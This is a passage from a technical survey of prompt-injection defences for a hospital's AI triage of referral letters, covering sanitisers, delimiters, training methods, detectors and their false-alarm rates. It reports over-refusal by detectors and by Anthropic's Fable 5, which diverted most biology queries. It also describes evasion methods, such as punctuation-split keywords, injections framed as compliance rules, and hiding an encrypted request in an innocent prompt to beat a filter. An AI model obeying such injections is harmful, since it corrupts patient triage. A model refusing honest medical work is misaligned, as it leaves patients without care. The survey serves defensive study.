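The extracting model also reads the hostile text, so the hospital should have an ordinary program check every field and reject anything outside the permitted values. That makes the form much harder to abuse, but the form still holds only the kinds of information its designer thought to include. A doctor who writes that a patient "isn't himself and his wife is frightened" may be describing the start of sepsis, and no field for temperature or symptoms captures that. The form suits routine referrals, and the hospital could use it to check a score based on the full letter, but it would be a poor replacement for the letter.

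### Deleting instructions and rewriting prose

If the model has to read prose, the hospital can try to delete only the instructions, but it is hard to decide what counts as an instruction. *VIGIL* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, includes a prompt for cleaning up tool descriptions. It deletes obligations ("must", "should"), requests that begin with "please", prohibitions ("do not", "never") and anything labelled as a warning. These rules make sense for a tool description, which only has to state what the tool does. But they would remove the request to see the man this week and the warning about penicillin from the clinic's letter.

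In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) make a better distinction by removing instructions addressed to an AI and leaving those addressed to people. They had GPT-4 mark the AI-directed instructions in 4,000 harmless texts, then trained a small language model to classify every token as part of such an instruction or not. The small model has 279 million parameters and can only label tokens, so an attacker can't make it follow injected instructions. For a second version, they added about 5,400 invented tool results, some containing attacks, to the training data.

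On AgentDojo, the second version of CommandSans reduced attack success from 34.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4o and from 16.0% to 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A detector that blocked whole tool results stopped every attack, but GPT-4o then completed only 7% of its tasks. With CommandSans it completed 77%, slightly more than with no defence. With the first version, however, Gemini went from completing 79% of tasks to 68% when there were no attacks, which seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that usefulness did not drop significantly.

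Results also depended on the kind of text. BIPIA tests models on realistic documents with instructions hidden inside them. On its questions about emails, the first version reduced attack success from 68.5% to 5.5%, but it made almost no difference on questions about code. The second version had extra training on attacks but did worse on emails, where 18.5% of attacks succeeded.

Das and colleagues then invited expert attackers to beat the first version. The attackers could read the source code and see which passages the program had deleted, but they didn't have the trained model. The attack success rate fell from 34.4% without the defence to 2.8% with it. Only two methods worked. One broke up key words with punctuation, and the retrained second version stopped every example of it. The other, which worked once in 360 submissions, presented the instruction as a third party's compliance rule.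 The researchers accept this as a limit of their approach, and it is more serious for a hospital than for the email agent in the test, because doctors often quote rules and guidelines in genuine letters.

Nobody has tested CommandSans on referral letters. *PARSE* (2026), which presents a rival sanitiser for professional documents, hypothesises that programs like CommandSans may wrongly delete formal language, such as "shall" in legal documents. A hospital could easily check this by running the program on a few thousand old letters and reading what it deleted.

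PISanitizer finds instructions by obeying them. It gives the document to a small open model and tells that model to do whatever the document asks. It then looks at *attention*, the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. If the document contains an instruction, the first token of the model's response should depend heavily on it. Each layer of the model has H groups of attention weights, called heads. If aₖ(l, h) is the weight that head h in layer l gives to token k, the token's score is

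sₖ = the largest value, over all layers l, of [aₖ(l, 1) + … + aₖ(l, H)] / H.

Taking the largest value stops uninformative layers from diluting the signal. The program then smooths the scores along the text, because an instruction usually spans several consecutive tokens. It groups nearby peaks and deletes the highest group if it exceeds a threshold. It repeats this process up to five times in case the document contains more than one instruction. An attacker who makes an instruction more compelling also makes it easier to find, because it attracts more attention.

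Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on documents of about 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, where a short injection is hard to spot. Without a defence, an attack combining known tricks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B in 97% of tests on government reports and 92% on research papers. With PISanitizer, it never succeeded on either. GPT-5 was much harder to attack, with a success rate of 13% on the research papers, which PISanitizer reduced to zero. The answers were almost as good as before, and cleaning took about 1.8 seconds.

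The test documents were papers, encyclopedia articles, news, reports and program code, which seldom ask the reader to do anything, whereas a referral letter consists mostly of requests. A model told to obey the clinic's letter would presumably try to arrange an appointment this week, and PISanitizer might then delete the doctor's request. CommandSans is at least meant to distinguish requests to people from requests to machines.

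*Paraphrasing* is an older method that doesn't require finding the injected instruction. A language model rewrites the whole document, which can break attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, such as those that a program has optimised token by token. But a faithful paraphrase will still contain the injected instruction. Paraphrasing can also make a finding such as "no sign of spreading redness" less definite, and the model doing the paraphrasing can itself follow the injected instruction.

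### Marking the letter as data

The hospital can avoid all this damage by leaving the letter intact and marking where it begins and ends. The simplest marks are *delimiters*, such as a pair of tags around the letter. A sentence in the wrapper then explains that anything between them is material to assess. If the closing tag is always the same, a sender who learns it can put it inside the letter, and any text they write after it will appear to come after the letter. The application should therefore generate a random tag for each letter.

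Akdemir and Levy measured how much tags achieve by themselves. Their application gave models a CV and an employer's list of criteria, and asked for a score from 0 to 4 on each criterion, where 0 meant no evidence. They inserted ten passages into the CVs and tested each on five OpenAI models under 24 arrangements of the prompt, for a total of 1,200 experiments. They counted an attack as successful if the share of zeros fell by a statistically significant amount.

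When the application supplied the CV as a tool result without protection, attacks succeeded in 54% of experiments. Adding tags reduced this only to 48%, and adding tags and explaining what they meant reduced it to 30%. Attacks succeeded least often, in 4% of experiments, when the application put the CV in a user message, inside tags, with a warning immediately before and after it that this candidate was trying to manipulate the evaluation. All of these successes were on the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano.

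The choice of model mattered about as much. Averaged over all 24 arrangements, attacks succeeded in 52% of experiments on GPT-4.1 mini and in under 1% on o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. Both models date from 2025. The success measure favours the defender, because each experiment covered 50 pairs of jobs and applicants, and an attack that helped two or three of the applicants might not have counted as significant.

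The only visible harm from the accusatory warning was that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. But Akdemir and Levy leave to future work whether their protections make honest applicants' scores less accurate. The hospital would need to know that first, because a model told that every referring doctor is a manipulator may stop believing them. A neutral warning that the letter comes from outside and can't change the scoring rules carries less of this risk.

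*Spotlighting*, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, extends the marks through the whole text. One version puts a special character between all the words, so that every part of the letter looks different from the wrapper. Another encodes the letter in a form that capable models can decode but wouldn't normally take for an instruction. In the original tests, attack success fell from over 50% to under 2%. Plain delimiters, the weakest version, have done much worse since. Yu and colleagues found that delimiters reduced the strongest attack's success only from 26.5% to 23.3% on gpt-oss-120b, and from 29.8% to 25.1% on Qwen3-32B. The stronger versions make the model read text unlike almost anything in its training, so a hospital would have to check that it still reads "39.5" correctly.

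### Training models to respect the marks

Marks work poorly if the model has never learned what they mean, so several groups have tried to teach it. In 2024 OpenAI introduced the *instruction hierarchy*, a way of training a model to rank its instructions by source. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then text from third parties, such as web pages. OpenAI used this method in GPT-4o mini, but Geng and colleagues still got injections past that model in 26% of tests on research papers and 50% of tests on program code. None of their injections succeeded in tests on news or government reports.

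StruQ, also from 2024, reserves special delimiters for the instruction and the data. Its designers trained a model on examples in which the data part contained an instruction and the correct answer ignored it. SecAlign, from some of the same researchers, added examples of the wrong answer. For each input x with an injection, the training set has a good answer y₊, which does the developer's task, and a bad answer y₋, which obeys the injection. Training then minimises

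−log σ( β × [ log (P(y₊ | x) / P₀(y₊ | x)) − log (P(y₋ | x) / P₀(y₋ | x)) ] ),

where P is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, P₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β sets how strongly the two may differ, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity gets smaller as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely. The model therefore learns what to avoid as well as what to produce.

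Only someone who controls a model's weights can train it in this way. Meta has released Meta-SecAlign, a pair of open models with this training that a hospital could run on its own computers. Geng and colleagues found that Meta-SecAlign lost some ability on certain tasks and remained vulnerable to injections optimised by a program. A hospital that rents a commercial model depends on the training its maker has done. It can still help by putting each letter in a separate message, under a role that the maker has taught the model to trust less, instead of pasting it into the system prompt. However, Edelman and colleagues showed with disguised user messages that models often misjudge the role.

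### INFUSE: the same attacks on different defences

Most of these results come from a defence's own designers, who choose the attacks and the models. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) compared several kinds of defence on the same attacks. Its benchmark gives an agent a computer terminal and one of 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or organising files. It plants one of 56 hostile instructions in something the agent is likely to read, such as a file, a file name or a program's output. Following them would mean, for example, stealing passwords, creating new administrator accounts or disabling safety checks.

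Without a defence, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models. More capable models were not always safer. GPT-5 completed 94.3% of its real tasks, but attacks on it succeeded 26.3% of the time, apparently because it often treated the hostile instruction as one more step in the job. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 12.6%. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, but they cut its task completion from 75.0% to 52.6%, which would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt a hospital's triage.

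Nguyen and colleagues compared defences on five fairly small models, choosing 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. *Instruction hardening* put the user's task in brackets and added an instruction to follow only the text inside them, repeating this after everything the agent read. Delimiters labelled each piece of outside text by type and added a reminder not to follow it. For paraphrasing, the model rewrote outside text as neutral information but kept code and numbers unchanged. Two *guard models*, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, blocked any text they classified as malicious.

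| Defence | Attack success | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | – |
| Instruction hardening | 14.3% | 43.9 |
| Delimiters with a reminder | 25.7% | 32.5 |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% | 16.3 |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% | 14.4 |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% | 14.2 |

The cheapest measure came first. Paraphrasing even made attacks slightly more successful on two of the five models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 14B.

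The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the researchers tested hardening, delimiters and paraphrasing on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the models. The three missing tasks were easier to defend, with attack success rates without defences of 15% to 26% in the full benchmark, against 30% to 52% for the other seven. Leaving them out therefore probably put hardening at a disadvantage, but it still performed best.

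Hardening's effect on task completion is less clear. The completion rate fell by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B, rose by 8.6 points for GPT-4o mini, and reportedly rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The Gemini figure can't be a general effect, because the undefended model completed 71.5% of its tasks in another part of the study with the same 20 attacks, so it could gain at most 28.5 points there. The study had fewer undefended runs for Gemini, so the gain may come partly from comparing different cases. Delimiters lowered the completion rate by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 points for GPT-4o mini.

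The attack success rates are also approximate, because a language model judged whether each attack succeeded. People checked a sample chosen to include many difficult cases and found that the model had missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent obeyed the injection. The rates also depend on the surrounding application. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial programming tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 102 worked again.

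A separate test on 400 combinations of task and attack gives current figures for SecAlign. Attack success fell from 25.8% on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B to 11.5% on the Meta-SecAlign version, and from 29.6% to 7.8% on the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The test did not adapt its attacks to SecAlign's training, and adaptive attackers do better against most of the defences described here.

A hospital should add hardening, because it can do so in an afternoon and the change uses only a few dozen extra tokens per letter and deletes nothing. The drop on Gemma is a reason to rescore a set of old letters afterwards, as with a shield.

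### Scoring a letter twice

Deletion is risky mainly because nobody notices when it removes the wrong sentence. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses deletion in a way that partly avoids this problem. When an agent is about to act on something it has read, AgentSentry repeats the step without outside effects, removes the instruction-like content, and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action. If the action depended on the removed content, the agent continues from the cleaned text and revises its plan. In tests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and the agents still completed 76% of their tasks under attack. AgentSentry raised a false alarm on 2.1% to 5.2% of harmless tasks, depending on the model.

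The hospital could score each letter twice, once in full and once after CommandSans or a similar program has removed any instructions to an AI. If the two labels agree, the deleted passages didn't affect the label, so it doesn't matter whether the program was right to delete them. If they disagree, a member of staff reads the original. At AgentSentry's false alarm rates, staff would read roughly 200 to 500 honest letters a day out of 10,000, though the rate for letters could be quite different. The second score doubles the cost of running the model, but that expense is small compared with the harm of a missed infection. The check won't catch a letter that contains a made-up fever but no instructions to an AI, because both versions will get the same label.

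## Screening input with detectors

A detector is a separate program or model that labels each input as hostile or harmless without changing it. The operator decides what to do with flagged inputs. Detectors are popular because adding one requires no change to the wrapper or the main model. But when most inputs are harmless, as with letters sent to a hospital, even a low false positive rate can produce many more false alarms than detected attacks.

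### How detectors recognise an attack

The simplest detector is an ordinary program that searches each letter for a list of phrases and character patterns that often appear in attacks. A match is strong evidence of an attack, but the list misses attacks worded differently. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports that 99.2% of the alarms from a list of 75 patterns were correct, but that the list caught only 14.1% of attacks.

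*Perplexity* measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a letter with tokens x₁ to xₙ, it is

exp( −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)] / n ).

A high value can expose the gibberish that attack programs produce when they optimise a text token by token. But the check can miss an injection in fluent English, which looks no stranger than the sentences around it, and it may flag an unusual-looking list of drug names and abbreviations. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that, of the defences it compared, rule-based checks like this one were the most likely to refuse safe prompts.

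A small classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples gives each text a score between 0 and 1 within milliseconds. Like CommandSans, it can't obey an instruction in the letter. However, it may learn to detect particular words instead of attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tests for this by comparing how often defences reject harmless inputs with and without those words.

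An operator can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge. The judge can take the task into account, so it is more likely to recognise that "do not give him penicillin" is addressed to a nurse. It needs more computation, and hostile text can manipulate it too. Anthropic uses a variant in which Claude assesses its own conversation after each reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that at a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The self-assessment adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. But the method looks for users who misuse Claude, and a model already misled by a letter may not assess that letter reliably.

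A *probe* is a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. Ye and colleagues used probes to study role labels. If **h** is the list of activations at one token, a linear probe calculates σ(**w** · **h** + b), where training sets **w** and b. The model computes **h** anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation, but a hospital that rents a commercial model can't use one because it can't see **h**.

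A *known-answer test* looks for an injected instruction by checking whether it overrides another instruction. The program tells a model to repeat a secret string and then adds the letter. If the string is missing from the reply, the model probably followed an instruction in the letter instead. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) shows that attackers can design injections to evade this test.

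In August 2026, Chen, Yin and colleagues compared most of these methods on the same material in *Beyond Over-Refusal*. They inserted hostile instructions into short texts for seven simple tasks, such as spotting spam and correcting grammar. The table shows each method's false positive rate and the share of attacks it missed, first when the inserted instruction was plain and then when it combined several known tricks.

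| Detector | False positives | Plain instruction missed | Combined tricks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (measured with Vicuna-7B) | 71.0% | 34.0% | 25.4% |
| Known-answer test | 49–50% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| Language model as judge | 61% | 47.8% | 5.1% |
| ProtectAI (small classifier) | 0.6% | 99.5% | 75.0% |
| InjecGuard (small classifier) | 2.4% | 77.5% | 0.9% |
| Prompt Guard (small classifier) | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
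| AEGIS (probes) | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

AEGIS, the researchers' own method, finds the direction in a model's activations that best separates instructions from ordinary information. It repeats this for several layers and flags a text if it falls on the instruction side in enough of them. The paper's text gives the false positive rate as 0.29%, but its table gives 2.90%. At the hospital, the lower rate would produce 29 false alarms a day and the higher rate 290.

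The result also overstates how well AEGIS works, for two reasons. AEGIS was built using attack examples from two of the eight attack methods in the test, including the plain instruction. As in PISanitizer's test, the texts contained fewer honest requests than referral letters do.

### Setting the threshold

Most detectors give each letter a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a letter counts as suspicious. A lower threshold raises *recall*, the share of attacks caught, but also the number of false alarms.

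Reducing a detector's false alarms can greatly reduce the number of injections it catches. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested a small classifier called PIGuard on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught nearly three-quarters of the injections but flagged 20% of the harmless tool results. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

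Some detectors have no acceptable threshold. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tried every threshold on three classifiers they had trained, looking for an F₁ score of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on harmless text from public sources about security-related subjects. F₁ is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flags that are real attacks. None of the classifiers met both targets at any threshold, and the lowest average false positive rate they could reach was 22.6%. When Shire and Kim trained one of the classifiers five times from different random starting points, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so an operator can't reuse a threshold from one version of a detector in the next.

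The number of harmless samples used to set the threshold matters too. *PVDetector* (2026) followed earlier work in using 100 harmless queries to keep the false positive rate at or below 1%. If an operator sets the threshold so that exactly one of 100 samples exceeds it, there is about a one-in-five chance that the true rate is above 3%. For the hospital, that would mean more than 300 false alarms a day instead of 100. The hospital has plenty of old letters, so it should use several thousand of them to set the threshold.

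### Ten hostile letters in 10,000

Suppose 10 of the hospital's 10,000 daily letters are hostile, and its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 9.5 hostile letters on an average day. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 honest ones, which is about 100. In general, if π is the share of letters that are hostile, R the recall and F the false positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

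πR / [πR + (1 − π)F].

Here the share of flagged inputs that are attacks is 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9), or roughly 9%. Perfect recall would hardly change it, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. A tenfold rise in attacks, to the 1% that researchers found among the hireEZ CVs, would have the same effect, but the hospital doesn't know its own attack rate.

This problem is hard to see in test results because attacks are much more common in test sets than in real post. The classifier in *The Mirror Design Pattern* caught 96% of attacks, and 88.5% of its alarms were correct. But nearly half of the 524 test cases were attacks, and it flagged 31 of the 276 harmless ones, or 11.2%. At those rates, the hospital would get about 1,120 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct.

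Accuracy, the share of all inputs labelled correctly, can be just as misleading. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) reports an accuracy of 92.4% for Microsoft's commercial service Azure AI Content Safety, which caught only 26.4% of the attacks. The reported figures imply that about a tenth of the inputs were attacks, so a program that never flagged anything would have been about 90% accurate. The service did rarely flag harmless inputs, with a false positive rate that works out at about 0.2%. At the hospital it would flag around 20 honest letters a day and catch two or three hostile ones.

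### Results on unfamiliar text

Liu's October 2026 study is the most useful for choosing a detector. It covers fifteen detectors that anyone can download, some after accepting a licence, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Two general-purpose models served as judges. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for the tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. The tool results contained no attacks, so every flag was a false alarm. Liu then planted attacks and repeated the calls. The study also used BIPIA, on which CommandSans had mixed results.

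| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

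The false positive columns use each detector's default threshold. The other three columns use a threshold that gives 1% false positives on the same material. This favours the detectors, because an operator has to choose the threshold in advance.

PIGuard's results show why a single benchmark is a poor guide to a detector's performance. Its published training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though not the attacks Liu used for testing. It also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than parts of a tool result. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on the wording didn't help. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between the audited part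 of its training data and any of the tests.

A detector's false positive rate on ordinary prose did not predict its rate on tool results. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results. PIGuard flagged one harmless message with complete confidence, although it said only that a password had been updated. Removing web formatting from a set of software documents cut PIGuard's false positive rate on them from 24.6% to 5.6%, so cleaning input before screening it can make a detector more reliable.

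The hospital's most likely attacker wants a different answer to the ordinary question, such as "urgent" instead of "routine". BIPIA includes such attacks, which change how a model does its task without making it take an extra action. A classifier called Sheltron caught 87% of them, while one of the judges caught 1%. Liu asked the judges about unwanted actions, which may explain the failure. A hospital that uses a judge should ask it explicitly whether the letter tries to influence its own score.

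The share of harmless inputs that a detector flags can depend on the mix of examples in the test. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a defence for a common standard that connects models to tools. The defence flagged 19.9% of harmless records in their original form but only 3.2% of those with extra text wrapped around them. The overall rate of 11.7% mostly reflects how many of each the test included.

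None of these tests used referral letters, and Liu left out closed commercial services. The hospital will have to test any candidate detector on its own old letters, which should take a day or two.

### Honest letters that look dangerous

*Over-refusal* means rejecting harmless input because it resembles something harmful. A defence that rarely refuses ordinary questions can still over-refuse often when harmless input sounds unsafe. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two jailbreak defences that refused fewer than 1% of questions about science, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts written to sound unsafe, they raised the refusal rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points. Versions of another detector, *PGuard* (2026), blocked 3.69% to 5.05% of harmless text queries from real users. At those rates, the hospital would have about 370 to 500 letters blocked each day.

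To reduce false alarms, Shire and Kim trained a detector on additional harmless examples that look suspicious. This almost eliminated false alarms on test examples written in the same way as the new training examples. Most of the false alarms on harmless text from public sources remained, and adding more of the same examples didn't solve the problem. Training examples that match the public text might work better, but Shire and Kim didn't test them.

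Medical text often sounds dangerous. Letters describe overdoses, poisons and infections, and a psychiatrist may quote the voices that tell a patient to ignore his doctors. A detector that wrongly flags such text will therefore do so repeatedly for the same groups of patients.

Detectors run by the company that makes the hospital's model can also raise false alarms. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with detectors that sent some requests to a less capable model. According to its launch announcement, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic had deliberately included a "safety margin" of requests that it knew were probably harmless, and at first it blocked almost all biology queries. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic said that a retrained detector had reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests, and that users asking about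 symptoms or laboratory results would see far fewer of them.

That caution makes sense when the alternative is helping someone build a biological weapon. But if a hospital uses such a model to score letters, a weaker model might score the ones about infections. The hospital should therefore record which model scored each letter, which it can do only if the maker discloses the switch. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic initially hid a different set of Fable 5's restrictions, on AI development, and later apologised and made them visible.

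### What happens to a flagged letter

Many applications stop processing an input once a detector flags it. Shire and Kim point out that this differs from a refusal by the model, which a user can sometimes get around by rephrasing the question. A doctor whose letter is filtered out may not know it was blocked, and so may not think to rephrase it.

The hospital should never reject a letter solely because a detector flagged it. With about 100 false alarms a day, five urgent patients would lose their place daily if one honest referral in 20 is urgent. This would stop fewer than ten attempts at queue-jumping, many of which would do less harm than a missed infection.

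A better rule is to send every flagged letter to a staff member who can read it promptly. At three minutes each, 109 letters take about five and a half hours, which is manageable. Staff should see the original letter with the suspicious passage highlighted, since people who know that nine flags out of ten are false may otherwise stop checking carefully. The sender gets the usual acknowledgement, so an attacker learns less than they would from a refusal.

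Flagged letters are harder to handle on nights and weekends. If unread letters count as routine until Monday, a patient with sepsis may die waiting. If they count as urgent, anyone can jump the queue by writing a letter that sets off the detector. The hospital could have the model give each flagged letter a provisional score, without access to the booking tool, and alert the doctor on call if the score is high. An attacker might then waste a few minutes of the doctor's time but wouldn't get an appointment. The model may still miss an emergency, so someone should also read the remaining flagged letters within a few hours.

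A vandal could exploit the rule by filling the staff's queue with hundreds of suspicious letters. The limit on letters from each sender helps, and staff can put letters from a sudden burst in a separate pile.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The best-documented detectors in commercial use look for jailbreaks, not injections. Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* protect Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while using 23.7% more compute and raising the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

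The first generation of classifiers checked the user's message and the model's reply separately. Attackers could evade these checks by scattering a forbidden request across harmless-looking fragments, or by having the model disguise its answer in terms that made sense only alongside the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the message check with a classifier that reads the reply together with the conversation, which worked better but used 50% more compute. They then added a first-stage classifier that needs less compute, so that the more demanding one examined only about 10% of the traffic.

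In the final version, a linear probe on Claude's activations does this first check. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, because otherwise a single odd word could set off an alarm. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. It blocks the exchange only if the combined score is too high. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the probe never blocks an exchange by itself.

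Anthropic paid people to try to make each version answer eight forbidden questions. The table shows how many attacks got detailed answers to more than five.

| Version | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious breaches found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
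| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, which is an impressive saving. The evidence on refusals is weaker than Anthropic's summary suggests. The "87% drop" compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%. Compared with the newer implementation of the original design, the drop is about a third, and the final version refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. The final version had one breach in 198,000 attempts and another version had two in 226,000, which is too small a difference to show that the final version is safer. All three later versions look better than the separate checks.

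A refusal rate of 0.05% would mean five letters a day at the hospital, but the hospital shouldn't expect a rate that low, because a hostile referral may differ from an honest one by a single sentence, while a request for nerve gas is very different from most of what people ask Claude. A detector can also recognise one attack method very well and another poorly. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls "in over 99% of cases", but this figure covers only that technique.

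A detector can't screen text that never passes through it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The hospital might have a similar gap if its scanner for faxed letters feeds the model by a route that bypasses the detector.

### Two detectors on one letter

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and the hospital flags a letter if either of them raises an alarm. An attack then gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they fail on exactly the same letters, it happens 10% of the time, and the second detector adds nothing. In between, if each misses a share m of attacks and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

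m² + ρm(1 − m).

Even a modest correlation of 0.3 raises the figure from 1% to 3.7%.

Real detectors often miss the same attacks. Some attacks in BIPIA ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. In Liu's tests, PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these. Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and none of the other detectors or judges caught more than 20%. Combining several of those other detectors and judges would still have missed most of these attacks.

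Detectors that examine different kinds of evidence are more likely to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, although all were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers, and used less compute.

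The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each detector flags 1% of honest letters, flagging on either alarm sends between 100 and 200 honest letters a day to staff. Requiring both alarms could reduce that to about one a day if the errors are independent, but the hospital would then miss 19% of attacks instead of 1%. AEGIS relies on a similar calculation. If seven layers each flag 10% of harmless texts and the program needs four votes to flag a text, independent errors would give a false positive rate of 0.27%. If the layers always agreed, the rate would stay at 10%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the layers may not be independent, so their formula may be too optimistic.

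The hospital can't run a probe on a rented model, but it can pair a small classifier trained on documents with a judge model that is given the triage task. Both can check every letter, because 10,000 short checks a day cost little compared with staff time. The hospital can combine their scores, as Anthropic does, and set the threshold by the number of letters its staff can read without delay. If that number is 100, the hospital can use old letters to find the right threshold and planted test letters to measure how many attacks get through.

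## What an input filter cannot catch

Better training would improve every detector described so far, but some hostile letters would still get through. The model may be able to decode text that the filter can't read. A sender can spread the harm over several letters, each harmless on its own. A letter can also lie about the patient without giving the model any instruction.

### A proof about cheap filters

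A filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects, because it has to check everything quickly. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under a common cryptographic assumption, there are language models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model, however it is trained, can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

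The assumption is that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are calculations with a fixed number of steps that nobody can skip or divide among several computers. In the best-known version, the solver starts with a number r, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this t times to get

r^(2^t) mod n.

The number n is the product of two primes, p and q, which only the puzzle's maker knows. The maker can replace the exponent 2^t with its much smaller remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Suppose p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who knows only that n is 77 has to square ten times to reach the answer, 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 directly. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can recover them from n in the time available.

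The proof then has four steps:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The solution serves as the key for encrypting a harmful request.
2. The attacker turns the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random to anyone without time to solve the puzzle.
3. The attacker uses these bits to write an innocent prompt. A program that generates text makes random choices, such as starting a letter with "Dear" if the next bit is 0 and "To" if it is 1. With the attacker's bits in place of random ones, the result reads like any other letter the program might write.
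4. The model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter that could tell this prompt from an ordinary one could also tell the puzzle's bits from random bits without solving the puzzle, which contradicts the assumption. More training examples wouldn't help, because the filter lacks the computing time to solve the puzzle.

The theorem covers only filters that see the text and not the model's internals. It also requires that the filter accept nearly all innocent prompts, and that those prompts vary enough to carry the hidden bits. A form like the one considered for routine referrals, with an age, a temperature, a date within the past year and 30 symptoms to tick, holds about 50 bits in total, which is too few for a puzzle and an encrypted message.

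### What the proof means for a real system

Ball and colleagues' proof uses a model they built to search its prompts for hidden puzzles, which ordinary models don't do. They concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that a filter supplied from outside should work with any model, and that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, attackers used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

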